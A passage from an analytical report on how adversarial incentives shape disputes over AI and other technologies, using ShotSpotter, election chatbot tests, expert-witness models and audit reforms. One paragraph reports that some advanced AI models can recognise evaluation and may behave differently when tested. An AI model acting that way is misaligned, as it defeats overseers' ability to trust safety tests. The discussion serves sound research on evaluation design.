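This differs from shading, where more data brings the two claims together. More data from Broward County would have made each side surer of its own figure. The same could happen with the medical chatbot. Suppose a fifth of its questions concern emergencies, and it answers 30% of those dangerously and 5% of the rest, for an overall rate of 10%. If the developer reports 5% for routine questions and the critic reports 30% for emergencies, both are telling the truth, but a regulator that took the midpoint would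 get 17.5%.

A similar argument began in 2021 over ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones in city streets to detect gunfire and alert the police. The MacArthur Justice Center, a nonprofit law firm that campaigns against the system, reported in *Research Findings* that police found no evidence of a gun crime in 89% of ShotSpotter deployments in Chicago over 21 months.

ShotSpotter's maker commissioned a reply from the consulting firm Edgeworth Analytics, published as *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* (2021). Edgeworth used the same dispatch records and argued that the code an officer enters at the scene doesn't show the incident's final outcome. A victim may already have left for hospital, or someone may find a bullet hole the next day. Even when a caller had reported a person shot, only 49% of the codes recorded a gun-related event.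 This is a good reason not to treat alerts without a gun-related code as false alarms, but it doesn't show that they were gunfire.

The company claimed that the system was 97% accurate, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. According to Edgeworth Analytics' *Shotspotter 2022 Accuracy Study* (2022), the company calculates these rates from possible errors that its clients report. The MacArthur Justice Center objects that Chicago's police never report an error when they find nothing, so the company counts those alerts as correct.

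Suppose both sides' rates apply to the same 1,000 alerts. Police find evidence of a gun crime after 110 of them and report five as false. The Center counts 890 as unfounded, and the company counts 995 as gunfire. Nobody knows what caused the 885 alerts they disagree on.

Courtroom experts also argue about definitions, but a judge can settle the matter by ruling on which one the law requires. In New Jersey, the 2007 order confined the review to whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. AI developers and their critics have no one to settle definitions for them until a regulator or a court takes up the dispute. Until then, they may be answering different questions, even when they use the same data.

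### What each side can find out

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in October's tests were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. On these questions, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one example NPR saw, Claude told a voter in Michigan that the registration deadlines were later than they really were.

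The researchers did not need anyone's permission, and both sides could ask the model the same questions, but they still disagreed about whether the test had covered Claude with all its safeguards active. Part of the research used an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to a model. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the API with the website in a separate internal study and found similar results.

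Anthropic's objection has some merit. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes two protections on the Claude website that an API test could miss: standing instructions that go into every conversation, and a banner that sends people with voting questions to a nonpartisan information service. But a banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer. The nonprofit's comparison bears directly on whether the answers differ, and publishing it in full would let others judge.

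Anthropic's post also reports the company's own tests, in which two of its models responded appropriately to at least 99.8% of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate ones. The models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. These figures measure whether the models followed company policy and looked for current information, not whether their answers were right, so they can't confirm or refute an error rate of one in three.

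Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* reports two developers' objections to how researchers accessed their models in a 2024 test of five models on voting questions. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the test had used a developer model, and Google pointed out that it had not used the consumer version of Gemini. A critic who wants thousands of comparable answers has good reason to use an API, so developers will often be able to raise this objection.

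Developers can also lack access to a critic's evidence. In May 2026 the startup Forum AI, which had used its own AI model to grade the responses, reported that almost 36% of four chatbots' answers to election questions contained a factual error. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data. In a lawsuit, Anthropic could probably have obtained that data.

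More often, the critic lacks data. Researchers who studied ShotSpotter in Detroit relied on the city's public data and a freedom of information request. They found no measurable effect on police response times, but one of them told Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) that fuller records on, for example, victims' outcomes could have made the study more conclusive. The MacArthur Justice Center says that ShotSpotter's maker has not let anyone audit the algorithms that filter out noises other than gunshots.

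Both sides can therefore gather evidence about how a product on sale behaves, but usually only the developer can examine its internal workings. Going to court doesn't automatically remove this difference. The New Jersey defendants went through four months of testimony without the code and got it only after Draeger had joined the case.

### When nobody has to decide

No official had to rule on the voting test or choose between ProPublica and Northpointe. In such disputes each side tries to persuade the public, mostly through the press. In *Special Interests and the Media*, Shapiro (2014) models this kind of contest and finds that two rival parties can leave the public knowing nothing, even when every disinterested expert agrees.

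Suppose the public thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. There is an 80% chance that the experts are unanimous, in which case they are right, and a 20% chance that they are evenly split. The developer and the critic know which it is, but the public does not. A reporter calls one expert at random and then asks the side that this expert contradicts for a comment. The reporter quotes both experts if that side has a credentialed expert of its own, and otherwise quotes only the first.

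Each percentage point of public belief is worth $10,000 to either side. An expert willing to contradict a united profession charges $600,000 to make up for losing standing among colleagues. When the profession is split, an expert charges only $100,000.

If every expert thinks the chatbot is unsafe, hiring one to defend it would turn a one-sided article into a balanced one and raise the public's belief that the chatbot is safe from 0% to 50%. That increase is worth $500,000 to the developer, so it doesn't pay the $600,000 the expert would cost. If the experts are split, the reporter's first call has an even chance of reaching someone who disagrees with the developer. Having an expert ready is then worth $250,000 on average, so the developer pays the $100,000 fee. The critic's calculation is the same. Articles therefore quote two sides only when the experts are divided, and readers can rely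 on that.

If the dispute matters twice as much to both sides, each point is worth $20,000. Contesting a unanimous profession is then worth up to $1 million and still costs $600,000, so both sides hire experts whatever the profession thinks. Every article quotes experts from both sides, and readers stay at 50%.

The average squared error of the public's belief is 0.05 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, the same as with no information. If reporters quoted only the first expert they reached, readers would be 90% sure of the right answer whenever the experts agreed, and the average squared error would be 0.09. So asking the other side for a comment makes readers' beliefs more accurate when the stakes are modest and less accurate when the stakes are high.

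Topics on which experts usually agree are especially vulnerable, because an unopposed quotation persuades readers more and the losing side therefore gains more by opposing it.

Milgrom and Roberts found that opposed interests could help an unsophisticated decision-maker, because each party reveals what the other hides. In Shapiro's model, the parties supply experts rather than facts, and readers can't tell a hired expert from a disinterested one. If only one party can hire experts, the public can always learn something, because readers know that party must have supplied the second expert and can ignore what that expert says. If both parties can hire experts, readers can't tell which expert was hired.

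A reporter with a known bias can also be more informative than a balanced one. If a reporter who dislikes AI companies quotes an expert who favours the chatbot, readers can infer that the first expert the reporter called favoured it too, since otherwise the reporter would not have called a second.

Shapiro had climate change in mind, and found that Americans who followed the news more closely were no more likely to believe in it, although they knew more about politics and science in general. In a small sample of countries, the public was less sceptical where journalists cared less about balance. Both findings fit the model, but neither rules out other explanations, such as differences in national politics.

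The model fits some AI disputes better than others. A reader who sees the voting test, Anthropic's objection and the nonprofit's reply may not know whom to believe, much as Shapiro would expect. But anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with the deadline on a state website. NPR's reporters also ran their own test, in which four of five chatbots offered lists of candidates to vote for after two or three prompts. Balanced reporting is more likely to leave readers unsure whom to believe when they can't test a claim themselves, such as one about how an unreleased model behaves inside a company.

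The courtroom models require a single decision that both sides are trying to win. The public decides which chatbots to use through millions of separate choices, with no hearing or deadline, and users can choose without ever reading about the test.

ShotSpotter did face such decisions, because cities had to renew its contracts. Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, shut the system down in 2024. CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand* reports that more than 72% of voters backed gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum in November 2026. Two weeks later the council voted 43 to 7 for a new contract within 30 days, and the mayor insisted on a trial first. The two 2021 reports had not produced an agreed answer in five years. Elected decision-makers will also weigh many things besides the evidence.

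### What each side gains

A developer's rewards often depend on the decision. Chicago accounted for 18% of ShotSpotter's revenue in 2020, according to the MacArthur Justice Center, so losing that contract would be expensive. But critics can benefit whether or not a regulator acts on what they publish, since a campaign group may still attract donations and a newsroom may still attract readers.

This changes how far a critic will shade its claim. In the earlier example with 400 shared answers, the critic claimed 11.5%, the developer claimed 8.5%, and the regulator's decision averaged 10%. If the critic claimed 20%, the regulator would almost certainly reject the claim and decide on 8.5%. At $10,000 a point, the drop from 10% to 8.5% would cost the critic $15,000. If the higher claim brought in more than $15,000 of extra donations, the critic would be better off making it, even if the regulator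 rejected it.

Lawyers and their experts also care about publicity and future clients, so this is a difference of degree. If an organisation exaggerates, officials and reporters may stop listening to it, which would reduce its influence in later disputes. This risk is less of a restraint on a group that doesn't expect to return to the subject.

Unlike most litigants, developers can also repair the product during the dispute. In the earlier contest over a ruling worth $1 million, a developer with the weaker case expected to net $40,000 by fighting. If spending $500,000 would bring the chatbot safely under the limit and guarantee that it stayed on sale, the developer would net $500,000. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, though it did not say whether the test was the reason. Such a repair benefits a critic that wants safer answers, even without a ruling,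 but not one that wants the product withdrawn.

The premise therefore holds fairly well for a developer that faces a ban or the loss of a large contract. It holds less well for critics, and for any developer that finds it cheaper to fix the fault than to defend it.

### Whether the decision-maker can check

The New Jersey court could question the programmer, order a review of the code and rely on tests with samples of known strength. The justices gave those tests great weight, reasoning that a machine with a fundamental defect in its code could hardly keep measuring those samples correctly.

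That reasoning is less secure for an advanced AI model. Unlike a breath tester, some AI models can recognise when someone is evaluating them and may behave differently. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators describe this concern, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says it is hard to learn much from results about settings other than the one tested. Mallen also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not pursuing long-term goals of their own, so the tests still have some value. The problem also matters less for some questions, such as whether a model gave the wrong registration deadline, because the answer is an error whether or not the model recognised the test.

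Missing records can prevent even a neutral investigator from reaching a firm answer. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Of these, 41,830 had a recorded outcome and 4,556 led to evidence of a gun crime. That is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome, close to the critics' figure of 11%.

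The Office made no recommendations. The company, now called SoundThinking, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspectors had audited how the police used the system, not whether it worked. It also quoted the inspectors' doubt that the data allowed a well-informed judgement of the system's value. The inspectors' neutral count had confirmed the critics' arithmetic, but it did not settle what the figures meant.

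Five years later the city still lacked enough evidence. Officials discussed in June 2026 how to evaluate the system when the company owned the data it had collected, according to CBS News. In November the city said it would test the systems of every company on its shortlist, including SoundThinking. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* gives no start date. A trial could include, for example, gunshots and fireworks set off at known times, which the earlier disputes lacked. These would serve the same purpose as the breath samples of known strength.

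A regulator is roughly in a judge's position when it knows the right answers to a test and can repeat the test on the version of the system that people use. Its position is much weaker when it has to take a developer's word for what happened inside the company, or when nobody recorded the facts.

### Which model fits which dispute

The five premises tend to hold or fail together, depending on where the argument takes place.

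| | Lawsuit or regulatory hearing | Public argument | Assessment the developer commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The decision-maker can define it | Each side picks its own | The developer helps to define it |
| Evidence | Both sides gather it, sometimes under court orders | Critics test what is on sale | One evaluator works on the developer's terms |
| Decision | A judge or regulator must rule | Nobody has to | The developer decides whether to release |
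| Rewards | Mostly follow the ruling | Also come from attention and sales | No opponent gains from finding faults |
| Checking | Questioning and repeat tests | Anyone can check visible answers | Outsiders see little beyond the report |

In lawsuits and regulatory hearings, the courtroom models fit disputes over AI about as well as they fit other disputes. The contest function describes how much the two sides will spend, including when one has far more at stake, and the models of selective reporting and shading describe what each side will claim. The main adjustment is that a developer may have repaired a chatbot by the time of the hearing, so a ruling has to specify a version, as the New Jersey ruling did for the Alcotest's software.

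Shapiro's model is the better guide to public argument. It gives a reason to expect press coverage to be least useful where the most money is at stake, whereas in court higher stakes can at least lead the parties to pay for more tests. Selective reporting still matters, because each side chooses what to give the press, but there is no reason to expect the two sides' selections to cancel out when no one puts the results together.

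An assessment that a developer commissions has no opposing side, so neither of these models fits. The right model depends on who will use the report. If the developer wants to know whether its product is safe to release, it both pays for the report and makes the decision. Dewatripont and Tirole studied this situation, and such a developer might do well to hire one evaluator to look for dangers and another to look for benefits.

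If the report is meant to reassure outsiders, the developer is more like a single party that chooses what to disclose, or a borrower that pays for its own credit rating, than a litigant. Outsiders must then discount the result for what the developer could have left out. They can do that only if they know the conditions of the work, and NPR's evaluators say there is no common standard for what such reports include.

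Time is one of those conditions. NPR reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 conversations and an evaluator can check 200 a day. The evaluator has a 55% chance of seeing the fault in four days and a 98% chance in 20. An honest report of "no fault found" is therefore much weaker evidence after four days than after 20. SecureBio disclosed how long it had, but a reader who saw only the result would not know to discount it, and there would be no opposing expert to point out how short the evaluation was.

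The same document can serve in more than one of these settings. The MacArthur Justice Center put its ShotSpotter study on a campaign website and filed it in a criminal case in Cook County, where a defendant wanted the judge to examine whether the technology was reliable enough to use as evidence.

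## Arrangements that change the incentives, and the evidence for them

In the chatbot case, the regulator could appoint its own expert, choose and pay the developer's evaluator, or keep experts from knowing which side wants their opinion. It could also require both sides to agree on the tests in advance, or pay for a case that nobody else can afford to make. A large field trial supports having someone other than the developer pay the evaluator, and a jury experiment supports blinding. The evidence for the other arrangements comes mostly from models and from what judges have seen in their own courts.

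### A neutral expert chosen by the decision-maker

An expert whom the regulator picks and pays has no client to please. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already lets American federal judges appoint their own experts. Kim compares experts chosen by a judge with experts chosen by the parties and finds that the better system depends on the price of an expert.

Suppose, as in the earlier example about the burden of proof, that the regulator is 60% confident the chatbot is safe enough. Each expert has a 60% chance of finding evidence, and the evidence points the right way 80% of the time. The chatbot stays on sale unless the evidence persuades the regulator that it is probably unsafe. A win is worth $1 million to either party, and a correct ruling is worth the same to the public. The parties can hire one expert each, or the regulator can appoint up to two.

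| Price of an expert | If the parties choose | Wrong rulings | If the regulator chooses | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Critic hires one | 28% | No expert | 40% |
| $100,000 | Critic hires one | 28% | One expert | 28% |
| $50,000 | Both hire one | 27% | Two experts | 22% |

The critic would pay more than the regulator for an expert because it benefits from winning even when the chatbot is safe enough. An expert finds evidence of danger 26.4% of the time, so the critic would pay up to $264,000. That 26.4% consists of 19.2% in which the evidence corrects a wrong ruling and 7.2% in which it is misleading. The regulator subtracts the misleading cases from the corrections, which leaves 12%, so it would pay at most $120,000.

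When experts cost $50,000 each, both systems use two experts, and the regulator makes fewer mistakes with its own experts because they report everything. The difference comes entirely from cases in which the developer's expert finds evidence of danger and keeps quiet, while the critic's expert finds nothing. At $100,000, the two systems do equally well. The critic still hides any evidence that the chatbot is safe, but the regulator would have left the chatbot on sale anyway.

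An appointed expert therefore suits cheap tests, such as putting a few hundred automated questions to the chatbot. A study that followed patients for a year might happen only if one of the parties wanted it badly enough. Kim adds that a judge who could make the parties pay, and didn't care how much, would always consult two experts.

A judge can also add a neutral expert to the ones the parties hire. Kim and Koh (2018), in *Court-Appointed Experts and Accuracy in Adversarial Litigation*, find that this reduces errors overall but weakens the parties' incentive to supply expert information. In the example, suppose an expert costs $110,000, the regulator appoints one, and the critic must decide whether to hire before the appointed expert reports. The critic's expert can now change the ruling only if the regulator's expert finds nothing, which cuts the value of hiring from $264,000 to about $106,000.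 That is less than the expert costs, so the critic hires nobody. The regulator is still wrong 28% of the time, and the public pays for an expert instead of the critic. If experts cost $80,000, the critic still hires one and the error rate falls to 23%.

Kim and Yoon (2019), in *Adversarial Bias and Court-Appointed Experts in Litigation*, find that a neutral expert reduces the judge's mistakes but also leads the parties to hire biased experts more often.

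Judges seldom use Rule 706, partly because many worry about interfering with the adversarial process. Another objection is that the appointed expert may not be neutral. Botelho quotes a remark that the idea of a "neutral, objective expert" is not widely accepted, least of all on scientific questions. If the parties have stopped searching, a mistake by the appointed expert is also less likely to be discovered. But Sidak (2013), who served as Posner's appointed economist in patent litigation, argues from that experience in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* that wider use of appointed experts would help judges and juries and lead to quicker settlements.

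For the chatbot, the regulator could appoint a laboratory to run the basic tests and leave the parties to pay for any more ambitious ones. The laboratory would still need the developer's permission, or a legal power, to test anything that isn't on public sale.

### Auditors the company does not choose

Appointing an expert is manageable for a single dispute, but a regulator with hundreds of sites or products to check usually relies on auditors, and the companies being checked usually hire them.

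The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to commission yearly audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

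1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to these re-checks earned more. The least accurate quarter received about $700 an audit and the most accurate half $1,050.

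The old system produced very inaccurate data. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% were in that range when re-checked. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the re-checks put 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, which for most plants was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

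The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from more honest firms joining the scheme. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

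Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but they did not randomise it separately.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. In the earlier chatbot example, reporting 8% instead of 10% raised a laboratory's expected profit by $150,000, because the developer became more likely to hire it again. Suppose the regulator only added re-checks, which had a one-in-five chance of catching the lower figure, and getting caught cost the laboratory $500,000 in future profit. The expected penalty would be $100,000, so the laboratory would still profit from reporting the lower figure. If the regulator also assigned the laboratories, the lower figure would no longer bring the extra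 $150,000, and the penalty would be enough to deter it.

The new fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, and the re-checks cost extra. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly raised an auditor's costs by more than the new fee raised its income, so little of the increase was profit. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. The state's new software picks the auditor, so officials cannot influence the choice either.

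This is harder to copy for AI because the Gujarat audits measured something definite. A second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. Two laboratories grading borderline medical answers can honestly disagree, and a bonus for agreement might teach the first to guess the second's grades.

Gujarat's regulator also had the power to punish plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them at least once, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a plant. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the trial filed no audit in a given year, often claiming that the rule did not apply to them. An AI developer that disliked its assigned auditor could likewise refuse access unless the law required the developer to grant it.

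With the chatbot, random assignment and re-checks would work best for plainly dangerous answers, because a second laboratory could confirm them by asking the same questions.

### Experts who do not know who is asking

A less drastic reform would still have the parties pay for experts, but through an intermediary. Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, suggested that the intermediary could pick a qualified expert and ask for an opinion without revealing which side wanted it. The party could no longer select a sympathetic expert, and the expert would not know which side to favour.

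Under the disclosure rules Robertson describes in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, a party that gets an unfavourable blinded opinion can withhold it and hire an ordinary partisan expert instead. This makes the procedure low-risk, which gives parties a reason to try it. But a party that uses a favourable blinded opinion must disclose every other blinded opinion it bought on the same question.

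Suppose the developer and the critic each ask for a blinded opinion, and blinded experts are wrong 5% of the time, a figure Robertson uses as an illustration. If the experts' errors are independent, the side that is right will have the only blinded expert to present in about 90% of cases, and the side that is wrong will have the only one in 0.25%. In the remaining 9.5%, both sides or neither will have one, and the regulator learns little from the blinding. Independence is an optimistic assumption because experts with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If the two experts always erred together, the wrong side would have the only blinded expert 5% of the time.

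Jonah Gelbach, a law professor, objected that parties might still shop around for blinded opinions. Suppose everyone knew that a test often missed real dangers but seldom gave false alarms. One report of danger would then outweigh one report of safety, so a critic whose first expert found nothing might pay for a second. Robertson replied that error rates are rarely known in expert testimony, which mostly consists of judgements by doctors, accountants and similar professionals. They may be known more often in AI testing, where a laboratory can measure how often its method catches deliberately planted faults. Gelbach and Robertson agree that the disclosure rule would keep such shopping from misleading the court.

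In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested whether blinding would make an expert more persuasive. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial in which the plaintiff's expert, the defendant's expert or neither was blinded. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of the jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them and moved the simulated damages by more than $100,000. Doubling the odds would raise the 46% to 63% if the plaintiff's expert was blinded, or lower it to 30% if the defendant's was.

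A party with a favourable blinded opinion would therefore have good reason to use it. But the experiment doesn't show that blinding makes verdicts more accurate. The researchers wrote the case so that the care was negligent, and a blinded defence expert still made jurors less likely to find negligence. Blinding improves decisions only if blinded experts are right more often than partisans. The experiments on allegiance make that plausible, but this experiment can't confirm it.

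In the follow-up studies in *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), jurors deliberated in groups. Juries also found blinded experts more credible, although other facts of the case and the jurors' own values still mattered a great deal. In a mock criminal trial, blinding helped the defence but not the prosecution.

The procedure requires paying an intermediary and, if the first opinion is unfavourable, a second expert. In AI testing the bigger difficulty is hiding who hired the evaluator, since an evaluator with access to an unreleased model knows that the developer granted it. Grading is easier to blind, because an intermediary could send the chatbot's 400 answers to a group of doctors without saying who asked for the grades or which company made the chatbot.

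### Agreeing on the test before seeing the results

A party can report selectively because it sees its results before deciding which to disclose. If the developer and the critic must agree on the tests before running them, and commit in advance to publishing every result, neither can choose which results to disclose.

In the earlier chatbot example, the average of 20 neutral tests was also much more precise than the midpoint between the two sides' most favorable results from ten tests each, so the two sides should agree on several designs. A single agreed design would remove the bias, but a chatbot with a true rate of 10% would still test below the 8% limit about 16% of the time.

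The two sides would still argue about what to test. Suppose again that the chatbot answers 30% of emergency questions dangerously and 5% of all others. A test in which one question in ten concerns an emergency gives a rate of 7.5%, which is under the limit. If four in ten do, the rate is 15%. Both sides can guess this before testing, so each will push for the mix that suits it. Asking more questions would make each figure more precise but wouldn't settle which mix to use. The developer has an advantage in these negotiations, because it may have tested privately and know which protocols its chatbot would pass.

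Australian courts have long had opposing experts define what they disagree about. The Queensland Law Society's *Briefing an expert in the Federal Court* notes that the parties should often try to agree on the questions, facts and assumptions before they retain anyone. The opposing experts then meet before the hearing. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence & Expert Witnesses*, they should narrow the issues and write a joint report listing where they agree, partly agree or disagree. One set of the court's draft instructions for expert conferences requires the experts to give reasons for any disagreement and forbids them to show drafts to the parties' lawyers.

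The court may then hear the experts together, an arrangement known as a hot tub. One of the first took place in a 1985 insurance case. The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) includes guidelines for these sessions, and Mondaq's *Guide to concurrent evidence in New South Wales* describes them as the norm in that state's civil trials.

Joint sessions could discourage shading, because a rival who knows the subject can answer an exaggeration on the spot. In the earlier model, that would make the regulator more discerning and so bring the two sides' claims closer together. How much joint sessions improve discernment is uncertain. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, opposing experts who could answer each other helped students much more on easy maths problems than on hard ones. But those experts were free to lie and did not have to write a report together.

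Such sessions can also show that the experts don't disagree about their own subject. In Oxera's *Using the 'hot tub'*, the Australian judge Steven Rares describes experts who reached different conclusions only because the parties had given them different assumptions. Nobody had asked either expert what they would conclude from the other's assumptions. Instead, the experts argued about the assumptions, although they had no knowledge of the underlying facts.

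The experts evaluating the chatbot could avoid this with a joint report that gave the rate as 7.5% if one question in ten concerns an emergency and 15% if four in ten do. The regulator would then know that it had to find out what share of questions concern emergencies, and could ask the developer for records of what patients ask.

Much of the support for joint sessions comes from judges and lawyers who use them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Using the "Hot Tub"* cites a 1999 survey in which 35% of Australian judges called bias the most serious problem with expert evidence, and another 35% named the way lawyers presented or tested it. *Merton and the Hot Tub* (Edmond, 2009) connects such worries about bias to senior judges' decisions to change the rules. These worries explain why judges wanted a reform, but they are not evidence that the reform made rulings more accurate. Joint meetings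 before the hearing also take up the experts' time, and a confident expert may win the argument there without being right.

### Paying for the case against release

The critic can't take part in an agreed protocol or a joint session if it can't afford an expert. American courts have dealt with this problem in criminal cases by holding that a defendant's right to effective counsel includes money for expert testimony, as Robertson and Yokum note.

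Kim's model suggests that such funding could greatly reduce the regulator's errors. Suppose experts cost $50,000 each and the critic has no money. The critic hires nobody, the developer has no opposing evidence to answer and so hires nobody either, and the regulator is wrong 40% of the time. If a public fund pays for the critic's expert, the developer hires one in response, and the error rate falls to 27%. The grant costs $50,000, but total spending on experts rises to $100,000 because the developer also pays for one.

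A regulator can also commission the case against a system. A developer's safety case is a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of advanced AI also review "risk cases", which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. Under the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in 2026, the evaluators look for faults, but none of them has the job of arguing against release.

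Someone writing a risk case would be much like one of Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, which raises the same question of how to pay for the search. A flat fee gives the writer little reason to look hard. In the earlier example, a small patients' organisation could offer its evaluator only $20,000 for getting the chatbot withdrawn, so nobody searched for dangers. If the regulator added $30,000, also payable only on withdrawal, the reward would reach the $50,000 needed to make a search worthwhile. The regulator would expect to pay only $7,200, because it would withdraw the chatbot 24% of the time.

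Paying by result has its own drawbacks. It rewards exaggeration as well as effort, and a regulator that owes money whenever it withdraws a product has a small reason not to withdraw it. Paying from a separate fund would solve only the second problem.

A more basic objection is that a commissioned opponent will argue against every chatbot, including the safe ones, so the regulator learns nothing from the mere fact that a chatbot is opposed. Disagreement between Yee's experts is uninformative for the same reason, since they always contradict each other.

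The regulator would therefore have to judge a risk case by what is in it. Forty dangerous answers that anyone can reproduce would be strong evidence. A list of ways patients might misunderstand the chatbot would be weaker evidence, because an author who found nothing but still had to write a report could produce one. The author would also need as much access as the developer's own expert, and the regulator could make that access a condition of keeping the chatbot on sale. A developer that could pick the author would be tempted to pick a weak one, so the regulator could choose the author at random from an approved list, as Gujarat does with its auditors.
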